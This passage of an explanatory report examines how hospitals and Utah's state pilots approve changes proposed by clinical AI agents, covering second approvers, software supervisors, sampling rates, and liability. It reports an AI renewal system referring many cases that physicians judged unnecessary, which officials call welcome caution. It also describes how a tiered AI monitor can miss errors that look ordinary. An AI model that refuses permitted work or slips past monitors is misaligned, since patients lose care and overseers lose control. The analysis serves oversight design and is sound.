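Other hospitals will soon face the same choice. Mount Sinai's pharmacy leaders are considering AI to verify inpatient orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The question driving Mount Sinai’s pharmacy AI strategy*. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *Pharmacy’s AI-Powered Future* (2026) describes chart summaries written for oncology pharmacists, who check some of the most dangerous drugs in a hospital. In March, FDB (2026), which supplies drug information to health record systems, previewed an assistant for pharmacists who verify hospital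 orders and an agent that queues prescriptions from clinic conversations. FDB aims the two products at different settings, but if a hospital used one company's drug data both to draft an order and to check it, an error in the data could pass both stages.

A hospital can keep the summary without weakening the pharmacist's check. The remedy suggested earlier for doctors would work here too: show facts chosen by a fixed rule before showing the proposal. For a high-alert drug, the pharmacist would calculate the dose from those facts before opening the summary or the agent's draft. In the heparin case, she would start from 80 kg, get 1,440, and see at once that the order was wrong.

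### Can software be the second approver?

Software already checks orders against allergies and dose limits, and its checks aren't affected by fatigue or deference to a senior colleague. It could take over part of a second approver's work, but how much it could take over depends on whether its mistakes differ from those of the agent and the doctor.

Fixed rules are the most predictable option. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a separate layer of rules that supervises clinical AI agents but gives no clinical advice itself. The rules are deterministic, so the same input produces the same result in every hospital. Its developers built it on a research collection of past hospital records and tried it through an operator's console, not in live care. They don't claim that it makes patients safer or reduces workload.

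A rule that rejects any weight-based dose calculated from a weight more than two days old would stop the heparin order. An ordinary maximum-dose limit might not, since 1,944 units an hour is a normal rate for a heavier patient. Rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated, so they would have missed the apixaban prescription in the earlier example unless someone had written a rule limiting how long the high starting dose may continue.

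A second language model can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but its independence is doubtful. If it reads the same chart, it may use the same outdated weight or rely on the same misleading sentence in a note. Showing it the first answer can make this worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can steer it toward either kind of recommendation. A model that sees "1,944 units an hour, approved by Dr Shah" is in much the same position as the primed nurse.

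It would be safer to give the second model the source data without the draft, let it propose a dose, and have ordinary software compare the two doses. A model from another developer might also make fewer of the same mistakes as the agent, though a hospital would have to test that. There is little evidence that any of this helps patients. Fan and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly evaluated agents for drug safety on past data or benchmarks, and that evidence of safer medication in practice remains limited.

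The largest attempt to build a software supervisor is at Stanford University. ARPA-H, an American federal agency that funds health research, has hired a Stanford team to supervise the AI agents for heart failure that other teams are developing in its ADVOCATE programme. (The programme has no connection with Advocate Health's name or pharmacy agent.) The supervisor will work in three stages, each using more computing power than the one before:

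1. A filter looks for outliers, meaning behaviour that differs from the normal pattern.
2. A set of rules screens for known problems.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth and gives its reasons for each claim, so that people can inspect them.

This design saves money because the expensive audit doesn't have to run on every case. But if only flagged cases reach the later stages, the system can't catch errors that the filter misses. If the filter flags half of the wrong orders, even a perfect auditor would miss the other half. The filter is most likely to miss errors that look ordinary, such as a heparin rate that would be right for a different patient. ARPA-H hasn't published how cases will move between the stages. The Stanford team could avoid the problem by also auditing a random sample of the cases that the filter doesn't flag.

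Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, who runs the programme, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agents it monitors. He wants it to monitor healthcare AI systems that keep changing after their release, which hardly anyone does now. ARPA-H also wants it to work for any disease. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will be the programme's outside evaluator, but the programme has only plans and contracts so far and no results.

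ARPA-H describes Stanford's system as monitoring agents continuously and detecting unsafe recommendations in real time. This differs from approving each change, because an alarm that sounds after an order becomes active can come too late. Updoc, one of the companies building a heart failure agent, plans a rule system, written by clinicians, that validates every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. This is closer to approving each change.

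Software can take over comparisons that need no judgement, such as confirming that a dose is within limits, that the old order ends when the new one begins, and that both approvers saw the same version. It can check all 1,000 orders this way, which no pharmacist can do with equal care.

A program acting as an approver can't supply the signature that American rules require from a responsible practitioner. It also can't see that the patient looks much thinner than the weight in his chart suggests, or call the ward to ask why a doctor chose an unusual dose. If the hospital's only second approver is a program, nobody besides the doctor has taken professional responsibility for the change.

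For these reasons, software is better suited to blocking changes than to approving them. A hospital can let software hold an order or refer the order to a person, but passing the software's check never replaces human approval. Holding orders can also cause harm by delaying treatment, so someone must be able to release a held order quickly and give a reason.

### A scheme for no, one or two approvers

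The scheme below follows from the risk grading and the evidence above. No hospital has tested it as a whole, and the times are assumptions based on the figures for reviewing notes and double-checking doses. Rules run on every change. In hospital, pharmacists also still routinely verify every drug order, but this doesn't count as an approval here because they start from the doctor's signed answer.

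| Change the agent proposes | Human approvers before it takes effect | Likely delay | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a refill that the prescriber has already authorised | None | Seconds | None |
| Add an allergy, marked as unconfirmed | None; a clinician confirms it within a day | None | 1 minute, afterwards |
| Finalise a note | One: its author | Hours | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Add a diagnosis | One: the responsible clinician | Hours to days | 1 to 2 minutes |
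| Renew a drug, or start or change an ordinary one | One: the prescriber | Minutes if urgent, otherwise up to a few days | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Start a high-alert drug or raise its dose beyond an agreed range | Two: the prescriber and a pharmacist | 10 to 30 minutes | 6 to 7 minutes |
| Stop an essential drug, such as an anticoagulant or epilepsy medicine | Two: the prescriber and a pharmacist | Up to a few hours | 6 to 7 minutes |
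| Remove an allergy | Two: a clinician and a pharmacist | Up to a day | 6 to 7 minutes |

The agreed range matters most for insulin. Doctors and nurses may adjust the dose several times a day, and if a hospital required two approvers for every adjustment, its staff would learn to give the second approval without checking. Two people should approve the first order and any unusually large change, and one person can approve small adjustments.

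When a change needs two approvers, both see the source data. The prescriber may also see the agent's draft, but the pharmacist sees only the drug and the reason from that draft and enters her own dose. If her dose matches the prescriber's, the order becomes active. Otherwise, it waits while they talk, and the prescriber has to sign again after any edit. They shouldn't settle it by asking a third person to vote, because the disagreement may come from a fact that only one of them has noticed.

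Suppose that 100 of the agent's 1,000 orders are for high-alert drugs, and that these contain 5 of the 20 errors. If the pharmacist spends five minutes on each, she needs a little over 8 hours. If the doctor catches 70% of the errors and the pharmacist catches 30% of the rest, the second approval stops one wrong high-alert order for about every 19 hours of her time. Reviewing the other 900 orders would take another 75 hours, or about 56 hours for each wrong order stopped, and most of those errors would be less dangerous. A second approval makes sense only where a single error can kill, because even for high-alert drugs it stops only one wrong order for every 2,200 or so orders of all kinds that the agent drafts.

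At night, a small hospital may have no pharmacist in the building. A remote pharmacist can approve a heparin dose as well as one on site if she can open the full record. If no such pharmacist is available, a second doctor or an experienced nurse is a reasonable substitute. The 2026 trial gives less reason to rely on a newly qualified colleague.

### The rule for emergencies

Some patients can't wait ten minutes. If the treating clinician believes that the wait for a second approval could cause serious harm, she can order the drug alone. The same applies to stopping one, as when a patient on an anticoagulant starts to bleed heavily. The agent may prepare the order but still can't activate it, and the exception should have limits:

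- It covers only the doses needed at once. An infusion may start, but the order expires after an hour unless a second person approves it.
- Automatic checks still run and still show warnings, but the clinician can override them with one click.
- Before anyone gives the drug, a colleague reads the drug, dose and route aloud from the syringe or pump, if a colleague is there.
- A pharmacist reviews the order as soon as it is active, without waiting for the end of the shift.
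- The log records who used the exception and why, and the hospital reviews its use each month. A ward that declares an emergency for a tenth of its high-alert orders probably has too few pharmacists.

The colleague's check is the weakest of these safeguards. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could have caught before the dose was given, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't recognise the mistake. Calculating infusion rates and programming pumps caused many of the severe errors, so a hospital will probably prevent more harm by working out emergency doses for each weight in advance than by asking a second person to repeat the calculation during a resuscitation.

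## When can a change go ahead without a signature on each one?

Hospitals and pharmacies already make some changes without a new signature each time, under rules that doctors or the state approved in advance. Utah is testing whether an AI can apply such a rule to prescription renewals. In October 2026, nine months after the pilot's public launch, a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The pilot has therefore produced some evidence about an AI that proposes renewals, but almost none about one that issues them without a physician's approval.

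### Rules approved in advance

A standing order is an instruction, approved in advance, that lets staff make a defined change without first getting a signature each time. For example, it may let nurses take blood from anyone who arrives with chest pain before a doctor has seen them. Medicare's conditions for hospitals allow standing orders (42 CFR 482.24(c)(3)). The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve each one, base it on recognised guidelines and review it regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must still sign the resulting entry promptly afterwards.

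Clinics use refill protocols in a similar way. The doctors might agree that a nurse can renew metformin for 90 days if the patient has had a visit in the past year and a recent kidney test. Any other request goes to a doctor.

Pharmacists can sometimes continue a treatment without involving a prescriber. In Utah, they may supply an emergency refill of a drug that the patient is taking and the pharmacy has on file, unless it is a controlled substance. Most states have similar rules, although Arizona and Oklahoma allow such refills only in declared emergencies, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

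| Arrangement | Who approves the rule | Who applies it to the patient | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | The hospital's medical staff, with nursing and pharmacy leaders | Usually a nurse | A practitioner signs afterwards |
| Refill protocol | The clinic's doctors | A nurse or pharmacist | Listed drugs, with a recent visit and tests |
| Emergency refill in Utah | The state | A pharmacist | 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed |
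| AI renewal in Utah, in the pilot's later phases | The state, by a temporary agreement | The AI | Listed drugs, for up to 90 days |

A pharmacist who hands over a blood pressure drug may notice that the patient is unsteady on his feet and ask why, even if no rule requires it. An AI that renews a prescription for the same drug works from the patient's answers and whatever records it can access.

### What Utah waived for Doctronic

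Doctronic runs a website where people describe their symptoms to an AI and can then pay for a video visit with a doctor. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing that suspends certain state rules for the company for a limited time. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant this kind of agreement only if the agency that regulates the industry also agrees.

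The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic use its AI to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's existing prescription. Despite the title, all parties have signed it. The licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlawful practice, and not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber. The state also waived several telehealth rules, including the duty to create and keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them. Federal law, including the rule on who may prescribe, still applies.

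The waiver of the duty to keep medical records matters for the patient's other doctors. Doctronic must log every step of the AI's decisions, but the family doctor won't learn from a log in the company's own system that her patient has another 90 days of tablets.

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves who they are through an outside identity service.
2. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
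3. The software checks Surescripts, the national prescription network, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks how well the drug works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue blood tests.
5. It either approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or refers the case to a doctor.

Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

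### The drug list

The agreement lists 192 drugs. Many are low-risk, such as vitamin D, antihistamines and laxatives, and the list leaves out insulin, warfarin, epilepsy drugs and all controlled substances. But it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Alan Smith, who chairs the state medical licensing board, pointed to blood thinners as a particular danger because a patient may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

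In May 2026 the AI office proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs from the list and adding conditions for some others. Before each renewal of apixaban, for instance, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any. The patient would get a 30-day supply at first, see a physician at about day 90, and have a review twice a year after that, with current blood results on file. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

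These conditions would help in cases like the earlier one of the woman on apixaban, whose bottle and records all show the same wrong dose. The questions about bruising might reveal the mistake if she had symptoms. Otherwise the AI would have to work out from the date of her clot that the high starting dose should have ended after a week.

### Three phases of review

Schedule B of the agreement describes how physicians' review shrinks over time.

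- Phase 1: physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase 2: for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- Phase 3: physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI referred and a yearly review of the whole system.

Sources differ on what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total and doesn't mention classes. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine groups, so 250 in each would make 2,250 cases. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the two versions could reflect a later change.

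The agreement lists several measures for moving between phases, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. The state added in an April letter that Doctronic must show consistent safety in Phase 1 before Phase 2 begins. This condition protects patients from an automatic move to Phase 2 at patient 251, but it does not specify how much disagreement between physicians and the AI the state would tolerate.

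About three months in, the pilot was still in Phase 1, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely.

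A physician still had to approve each renewal in October, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so the pilot was apparently still in Phase 1. The agreement's 12 months ended that month. It allows one extension of up to a year, which the state has probably granted, since accounts from November describe the service as still running.

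### The results so far

In May, Utah published figures for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician. When it proposed a renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When the AI referred a case, the physician thought this was appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31%.

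For 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a renewal (720) | 655 | 65 needed more information first |
| Referred the case (280) | 193 | 87 didn't need referral |

The physicians therefore thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a closer look, and the AI referred 193 of them, or about three quarters. In Phase 3 it would have sent the other 65 to the pharmacy without anyone checking first. Many of those renewals would probably have been harmless, since a physician may want a blood test without having found the prescription dangerous. But the three-quarters figure is more relevant to working without a signature than the 91%, because it measures how often the AI stopped when it should have.

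The office described the overcaution as welcome in a new system and said it was not in a hurry to reduce it. The office will have to be careful when it does, because making the AI refer fewer of the 87 unnecessary cases could also make it refer fewer of the 193 that needed a physician.

The five-month figures also come from Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which notes that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. These physicians aren't independent of the company, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered.

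Later figures are less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the reports, which show that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the state's earlier figures. The later rate may be lower because it includes everyone who asked, while the state counted only patients who got through the identity and prescription checks.

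Two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. That is 2.2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, and a higher rate if they reviewed fewer. Doctronic says publicly that doctors agreed with its AI 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. Their findings should be more informative than anything published so far, provided the clinicians can see both what the AI decided and how each patient did afterwards.

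### The medical board's objections

The medical board learned about the pilot only after it was running. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

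The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. The state also complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting, and invited board members to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

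The state's main argument is a good reason not to stop Phase 1, where the patient gets at least the review that a busy clinic would provide. But it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases. The pilot is meant to test whether renewals can go ahead without a physician's approval, and by Phase 3 at least 90% of them would never get a physician's review.

The board may also be overstating how much thought goes into an ordinary renewal. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests from patients she doesn't know and spends little time on each. If that is the alternative, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. A fair comparison would need data on how often such doctors renew drugs they should have questioned, and the AI office admits that these data are limited.

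### Can the AI see the patient's record?

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has supplied, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or the notes from last week's visit. If a doctor stopped a drug at that visit, the old prescription may still look active. The woman with epilepsy in the earlier example stayed on a duplicate drug because of the same gap. The AI can ask a patient about changes, but the patient may not know that their kidney function has fallen.

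Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, an instruction to refer every patient with failing kidneys works only if the AI can find out which patients those are.

The AI office addressed this in its May memorandum and considered three options:

| Option | What would happen |
|---|---|
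| A: require access | The AI could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video visit |
| B: encourage access | Doctronic would recommend one of these and record why a patient declined |
| C: no change | The pilot would continue without the record |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended option B. It reasoned that emergency doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists also often work without a full record, and that option A would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Their records may be scattered or unavailable.

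The office acknowledged that its comparison has limits, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may have known him for years. It also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

Two of its reasons for choosing B are weaker than they look. It relied partly on physicians reviewing every renewal, but that review ends after Phase 1. It also wrote that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests, and spironolactone, the drug in the earlier example of a late potassium result. Under the same memorandum, blood tests are also needed before some renewals of apixaban and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

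A middle course would require the record only for drugs whose safety depends on a recent result. A patient could get another 90 days of an antihistamine without the record. For spironolactone, the AI would have to find a recent potassium result or refer the patient to a doctor.

### Nolla and August AI

On 5 October 2026, Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, go further by allowing its AI to start patients on a drug without an earlier decision by a doctor. Patients photograph their faces with a phone and answer questions about their health. The AI grades their acne and can choose among eight creams, gels and other skin treatments. The service is only for adults with mild to moderate acne, and it can't prescribe pills.

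| | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | Nolla: new prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of prescriptions after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampling after that | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Reports disagree on how many physicians must approve each prescription at the start. HealthDay mentions "a physician", while the Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that Nolla's agreement requires two during an initial four-week stage covering at least 100 patients. Two is more likely to be right, because the Western Journal attributes the number to the agreement and HealthDay's wording may just be loose. If so, Utah has used a form of multi-party approval for acne cream that it didn't write into the agreement for blood thinners.

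The severity of a possible mistake matters more here than whether a drug is being started or renewed, though starting one is normally the bigger decision. The most likely side effects of Nolla's treatments are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream, so a weekly review would find most mistakes before they did much harm. A patient taking apixaban could have a serious bleed within a week, so Doctronic's second phase would need a much faster review than Nolla's to give similar protection. The state's April letter requires review "soon after" a renewal but gives no deadline.

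A missed diagnosis is a more serious risk for Nolla than side effects. Something that looks like acne in a photograph may be another condition, and a patient who receives a prescription may see no reason to visit a doctor.

Utah also approved a pilot by August AI, which will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Its software compares each request with Surescripts data and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Prescribers will initially review refills before patients receive them, then move to reviewing them afterwards. HealthDay reports that August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. Requiring approval is a clearer safeguard than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, although regulators still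 have to decide what evidence would justify the reduction.

Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed up for the state's programme.

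### How much can 250 cases prove?

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident only that the AI's true rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 cases would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Highest error rate that still fits | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
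|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than these upper limits. But a state that wants to rule out a rate above one serious error in 10,000 renewals would need about 30,000 reviews that find no serious errors. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see, but physicians in the experiments described earlier often missed them.

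Spreading the cases across many drugs weakens the evidence further. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average about 1.3 per drug. If 12 of the 250 took an anticoagulant and the AI handled all 12 safely, its rate of serious errors with anticoagulants could still be as high as 22%. A good record with antihistamines and laxatives wouldn't show that the AI renews anticoagulants safely, because it needs different information to do that.

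A threshold based on agreement has a similar problem. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. At the lower end, they would disagree with about one renewal in nine.

Doctronic or its suppliers may also change the AI after the reviews. A new language model, a reworded question or a different rule for referring patients could alter its decisions, and the earlier cases would then be evidence only about the old version. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, raises a related concern that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. A hospital or state could again require approval before issue for a set number of cases after each major change.

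Sampling in Phase 3 is better at measuring overall quality than at finding individual mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five are seriously wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance. The reviewer then has to recognise the error, and by that time the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks. Reviewing every anticoagulant renewal and 2% of antihistamine renewals would make better use of the same physicians' time.

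### What does agreement with a physician prove?

A high agreement rate can mean that the AI is right, that most requests are easy, or that the reviewer isn't looking closely. The Utah figures show how much the easy cases contribute. In the table of 1,000 requests, the physicians would apparently have renewed 742: the 655 proposals they accepted and the 87 referrals they thought unnecessary. Software that approved everything would therefore have agreed with them 74% of the time. The AI agreed with them in 848 cases, or 85%. The difference between these rates is a better measure of the AI's judgment than either rate alone.

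Automation bias can raise the agreement rate too, so a company could reach its threshold sooner because its physicians had become less careful. Planted errors would help detect this.

The log will also show agreement when the AI and a careful physician both lack the same fact, such as a recent hospital stay for a bleeding ulcer in a patient who takes rivaroxaban.

A stronger test would have two physicians decide each case without seeing the AI's answer. One would get only what the AI had gathered, and the other the full record. If the first physician disagreed with the AI, the AI's reasoning might be at fault. If only the second disagreed, the AI had probably missed something in the record. The two physicians would also sometimes disagree when neither had better information, and how often they did would show how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

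None of this replaces tracking what happens to patients. Doctronic has cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study, by people at the company, compared plans for new complaints, not renewals of long-term drugs. A more useful study of renewals would compare bleeds, falls, hospital admissions and weeks without medication between patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed and similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

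### Leaving the dose to fixed rules

Everything Utah has approved for Doctronic keeps the dose the same. Treating heart failure is harder because doctors usually raise the doses of several drugs in steps while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. Teams in ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme are building agents for patients with heart failure. Requiring a signature for each step would delay treatment, but a wrong dose change could cause a fall or a dangerous heart rhythm.

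One way to reduce the risk is to have a language model talk to the patient and collect the facts, while a fixed table written by clinicians determines the dose. The rule system that Updoc plans, described earlier, is close to this.

An invented rule for spironolactone shows how changes might go ahead without a signature on each one. Four weeks after a patient starts on 25 mg, the software looks for a blood test from the past three days. If potassium is below 5.0 mmol/L and kidney function is stable, the software raises the dose to 50 mg. If potassium is between 5.0 and 5.5, the dose stays the same. If potassium is above 5.5 or there is no recent test, the software changes nothing and alerts a clinician at once.

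This is much like a standing order, and a hospital could approve it in the same way. Staff can test the table far more thoroughly than they can test a language model, by running every combination of potassium range and kidney result through it before using it for any patient.

The inputs are the weak point. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit woozy when I stand up" and the language model records no dizziness, the software will use the wrong row of the table, even if it works as designed. It is safer to take numbers directly from the laboratory or a connected blood pressure cuff, and to have the patient confirm the rest in plain words. Clinicians also have to decide which patients the table doesn't suit, such as those on dialysis, and the software has to identify those patients reliably.

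Fixed rules make an agent easier to check in advance, but they don't show that patients will do better.

### Orders that stand unless someone vetoes them

Another arrangement lets a clinician stop a change without requiring her to approve it. The software proposes an order, notifies her, and activates the order after a set time unless she objects. This gives more protection than reviewing the order afterwards, because she can act before the patient gets the drug. But because silence counts as approval, the record can't show whether she considered the order or never saw it.

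The case for a veto is strongest when doing nothing is also dangerous. After a kidney transplant, patients take tacrolimus. Too little can let the body reject the new kidney and too much can damage it, so doctors adjust the dose based on blood levels. Suppose that at noon a system proposes a lower dose because the morning's level was too high, and the next dose is due at 8 p.m. If the proposal needs a signature and nobody signs by then, the patient gets the old dose, which is already known to be too high.

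To estimate the trade-off roughly, suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, 20 of them wrong. The clinician opens 90% of the proposals in time and catches 70% of the errors in those she opens.

| Rule | Wrong changes that take effect | Correct changes that miss their time |
|---|---|---|
| The order needs a signature | About 5 | 98 |
| The order stands unless vetoed | About 7 | 0 |

The veto lets through two more wrong changes and gets 98 correct ones to patients on time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong change does compared with a late one. It may well be worthwhile for tacrolimus adjustments within a narrow range, but it almost certainly isn't for a first dose of heparin. An urgent first dose needs a clinician's attention in any case.

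The numbers also depend on clinicians opening 90% of the proposals. That share could fall if they learn that orders go ahead anyway, and a veto that nobody uses provides no review. A hospital could limit the danger by starting the veto period only after a named clinician on duty confirms that she is available. It could also allow the veto process only for small dose changes and require a signature for everything else. In American hospitals, the process would also have to satisfy the Medicare signing rules described earlier, and a clinician's silence probably wouldn't.

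### Missed medication and lost review

People who can't renew a prescription may go without a drug they need. The AI office cites estimates that failing to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. Faster renewal can prevent only some of this, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects or cost, or forget to take them. The estimates don't measure how much an AI renewal service would prevent.

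The pilot's benefits are plausible. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary from March 2026, lists cost and shortages of doctors among the barriers the pilot addresses. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can answer in minutes, at night and in several languages. But about three months into the pilot, the office wrote that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had planned most of those measurements for later phases.

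However, a renewal is sometimes the only reason a patient and a doctor are in touch. Smith told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed. A doctor reviewing a renewal request may notice that the patient is overdue for a kidney test or no longer needs the drug. The agreement requires patients to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, which preserves some of this review if the limit is low enough.

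Doctors and pharmacists could remove some of the delay without an AI. If a drug is routine, the doctor can authorise a year of refills at one visit, so nobody has to make a new decision every 90 days. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how much time this saves doctors. If a patient runs out unexpectedly, a pharmacist's emergency refill can cover 30 days while the patient arranges a visit.

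Neither option does much for patients with no regular doctor. An AI renewal service could help these patients most, but losing a physician's review is also most dangerous for them, because they are the least likely to have an up-to-date record for the AI to read or another clinician who would notice its mistake.

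## Who answers for harm when the agent proposed the change?

In the United States, the clinician who signed the order is most likely to be held liable for the harm, because malpractice law has long-established rules for judging doctors and almost none for judging AI agents. The clinician's hospital may share the liability. It is harder to hold the developer liable while a clinician approves each change, and it would probably become easier if no one did.

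Much of the answer to this question is prediction. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that judges haven't settled who would be responsible for mistakes in Utah's renewal pilot, mainly because nobody has brought the question to them.

### A wrong dose of digoxin

In a hypothetical case, a 76-year-old man takes 125 micrograms of digoxin a day to slow a fast, irregular heartbeat. His heart rate is still too high, so an agent at his hospital's clinic drafts an increase to 250 micrograms. The kidneys clear digoxin from the body. The draft shows a normal kidney test, but the test is ten months old and its date appears in small type. Three weeks ago, staff scanned into his record a letter from another hospital saying that his kidney function had halved, but the agent never retrieved it.

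Dr Rao finds the draft among 40 others at the end of her clinic and signs it after eight seconds. The pharmacy supplies the tablets. Over the next two weeks, digoxin builds up in the man's blood until his heart slows dangerously. He collapses and breaks a hip.

### The doctor who signed

To win a malpractice case against Dr Rao, the patient has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered damage. She was treating him and he has a broken hip, so the dispute would be about whether she fell below the standard and whether that caused the fracture.

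The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. Physicians must apply it independently, whatever an algorithm recommends, according to an analysis by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. There is little case law on AI, so the analysis draws on older disputes. For example, courts have let patients sue practitioners who relied on an intake form that didn't ask for a complete history. An agent that searches only part of the record creates much the same problem.

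Most competent doctors would want a recent kidney test before doubling a dose of digoxin, so "the agent proposed it" is a poor defence for approving the change without one. Dr Rao would be in a stronger position if the draft had shown a normal test from the previous week and nothing in the record had contradicted it. She could then have met the standard of care even though the dose harmed the patient.

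Malpractice law also favours customary treatment. If an agent suggests an unusual dose, a doctor who follows it and harms the patient is more exposed to liability than one who ignores it and gives the usual dose, even when the agent was right. This gives doctors a reason to follow an agent only when they already agree with it. But custom can change, and Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite legal scholars who argue that failing to consult a good AI tool could one day itself be malpractice. They advise doctors to record their reasons for accepting or rejecting software's suggestions.

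### What mock jurors think

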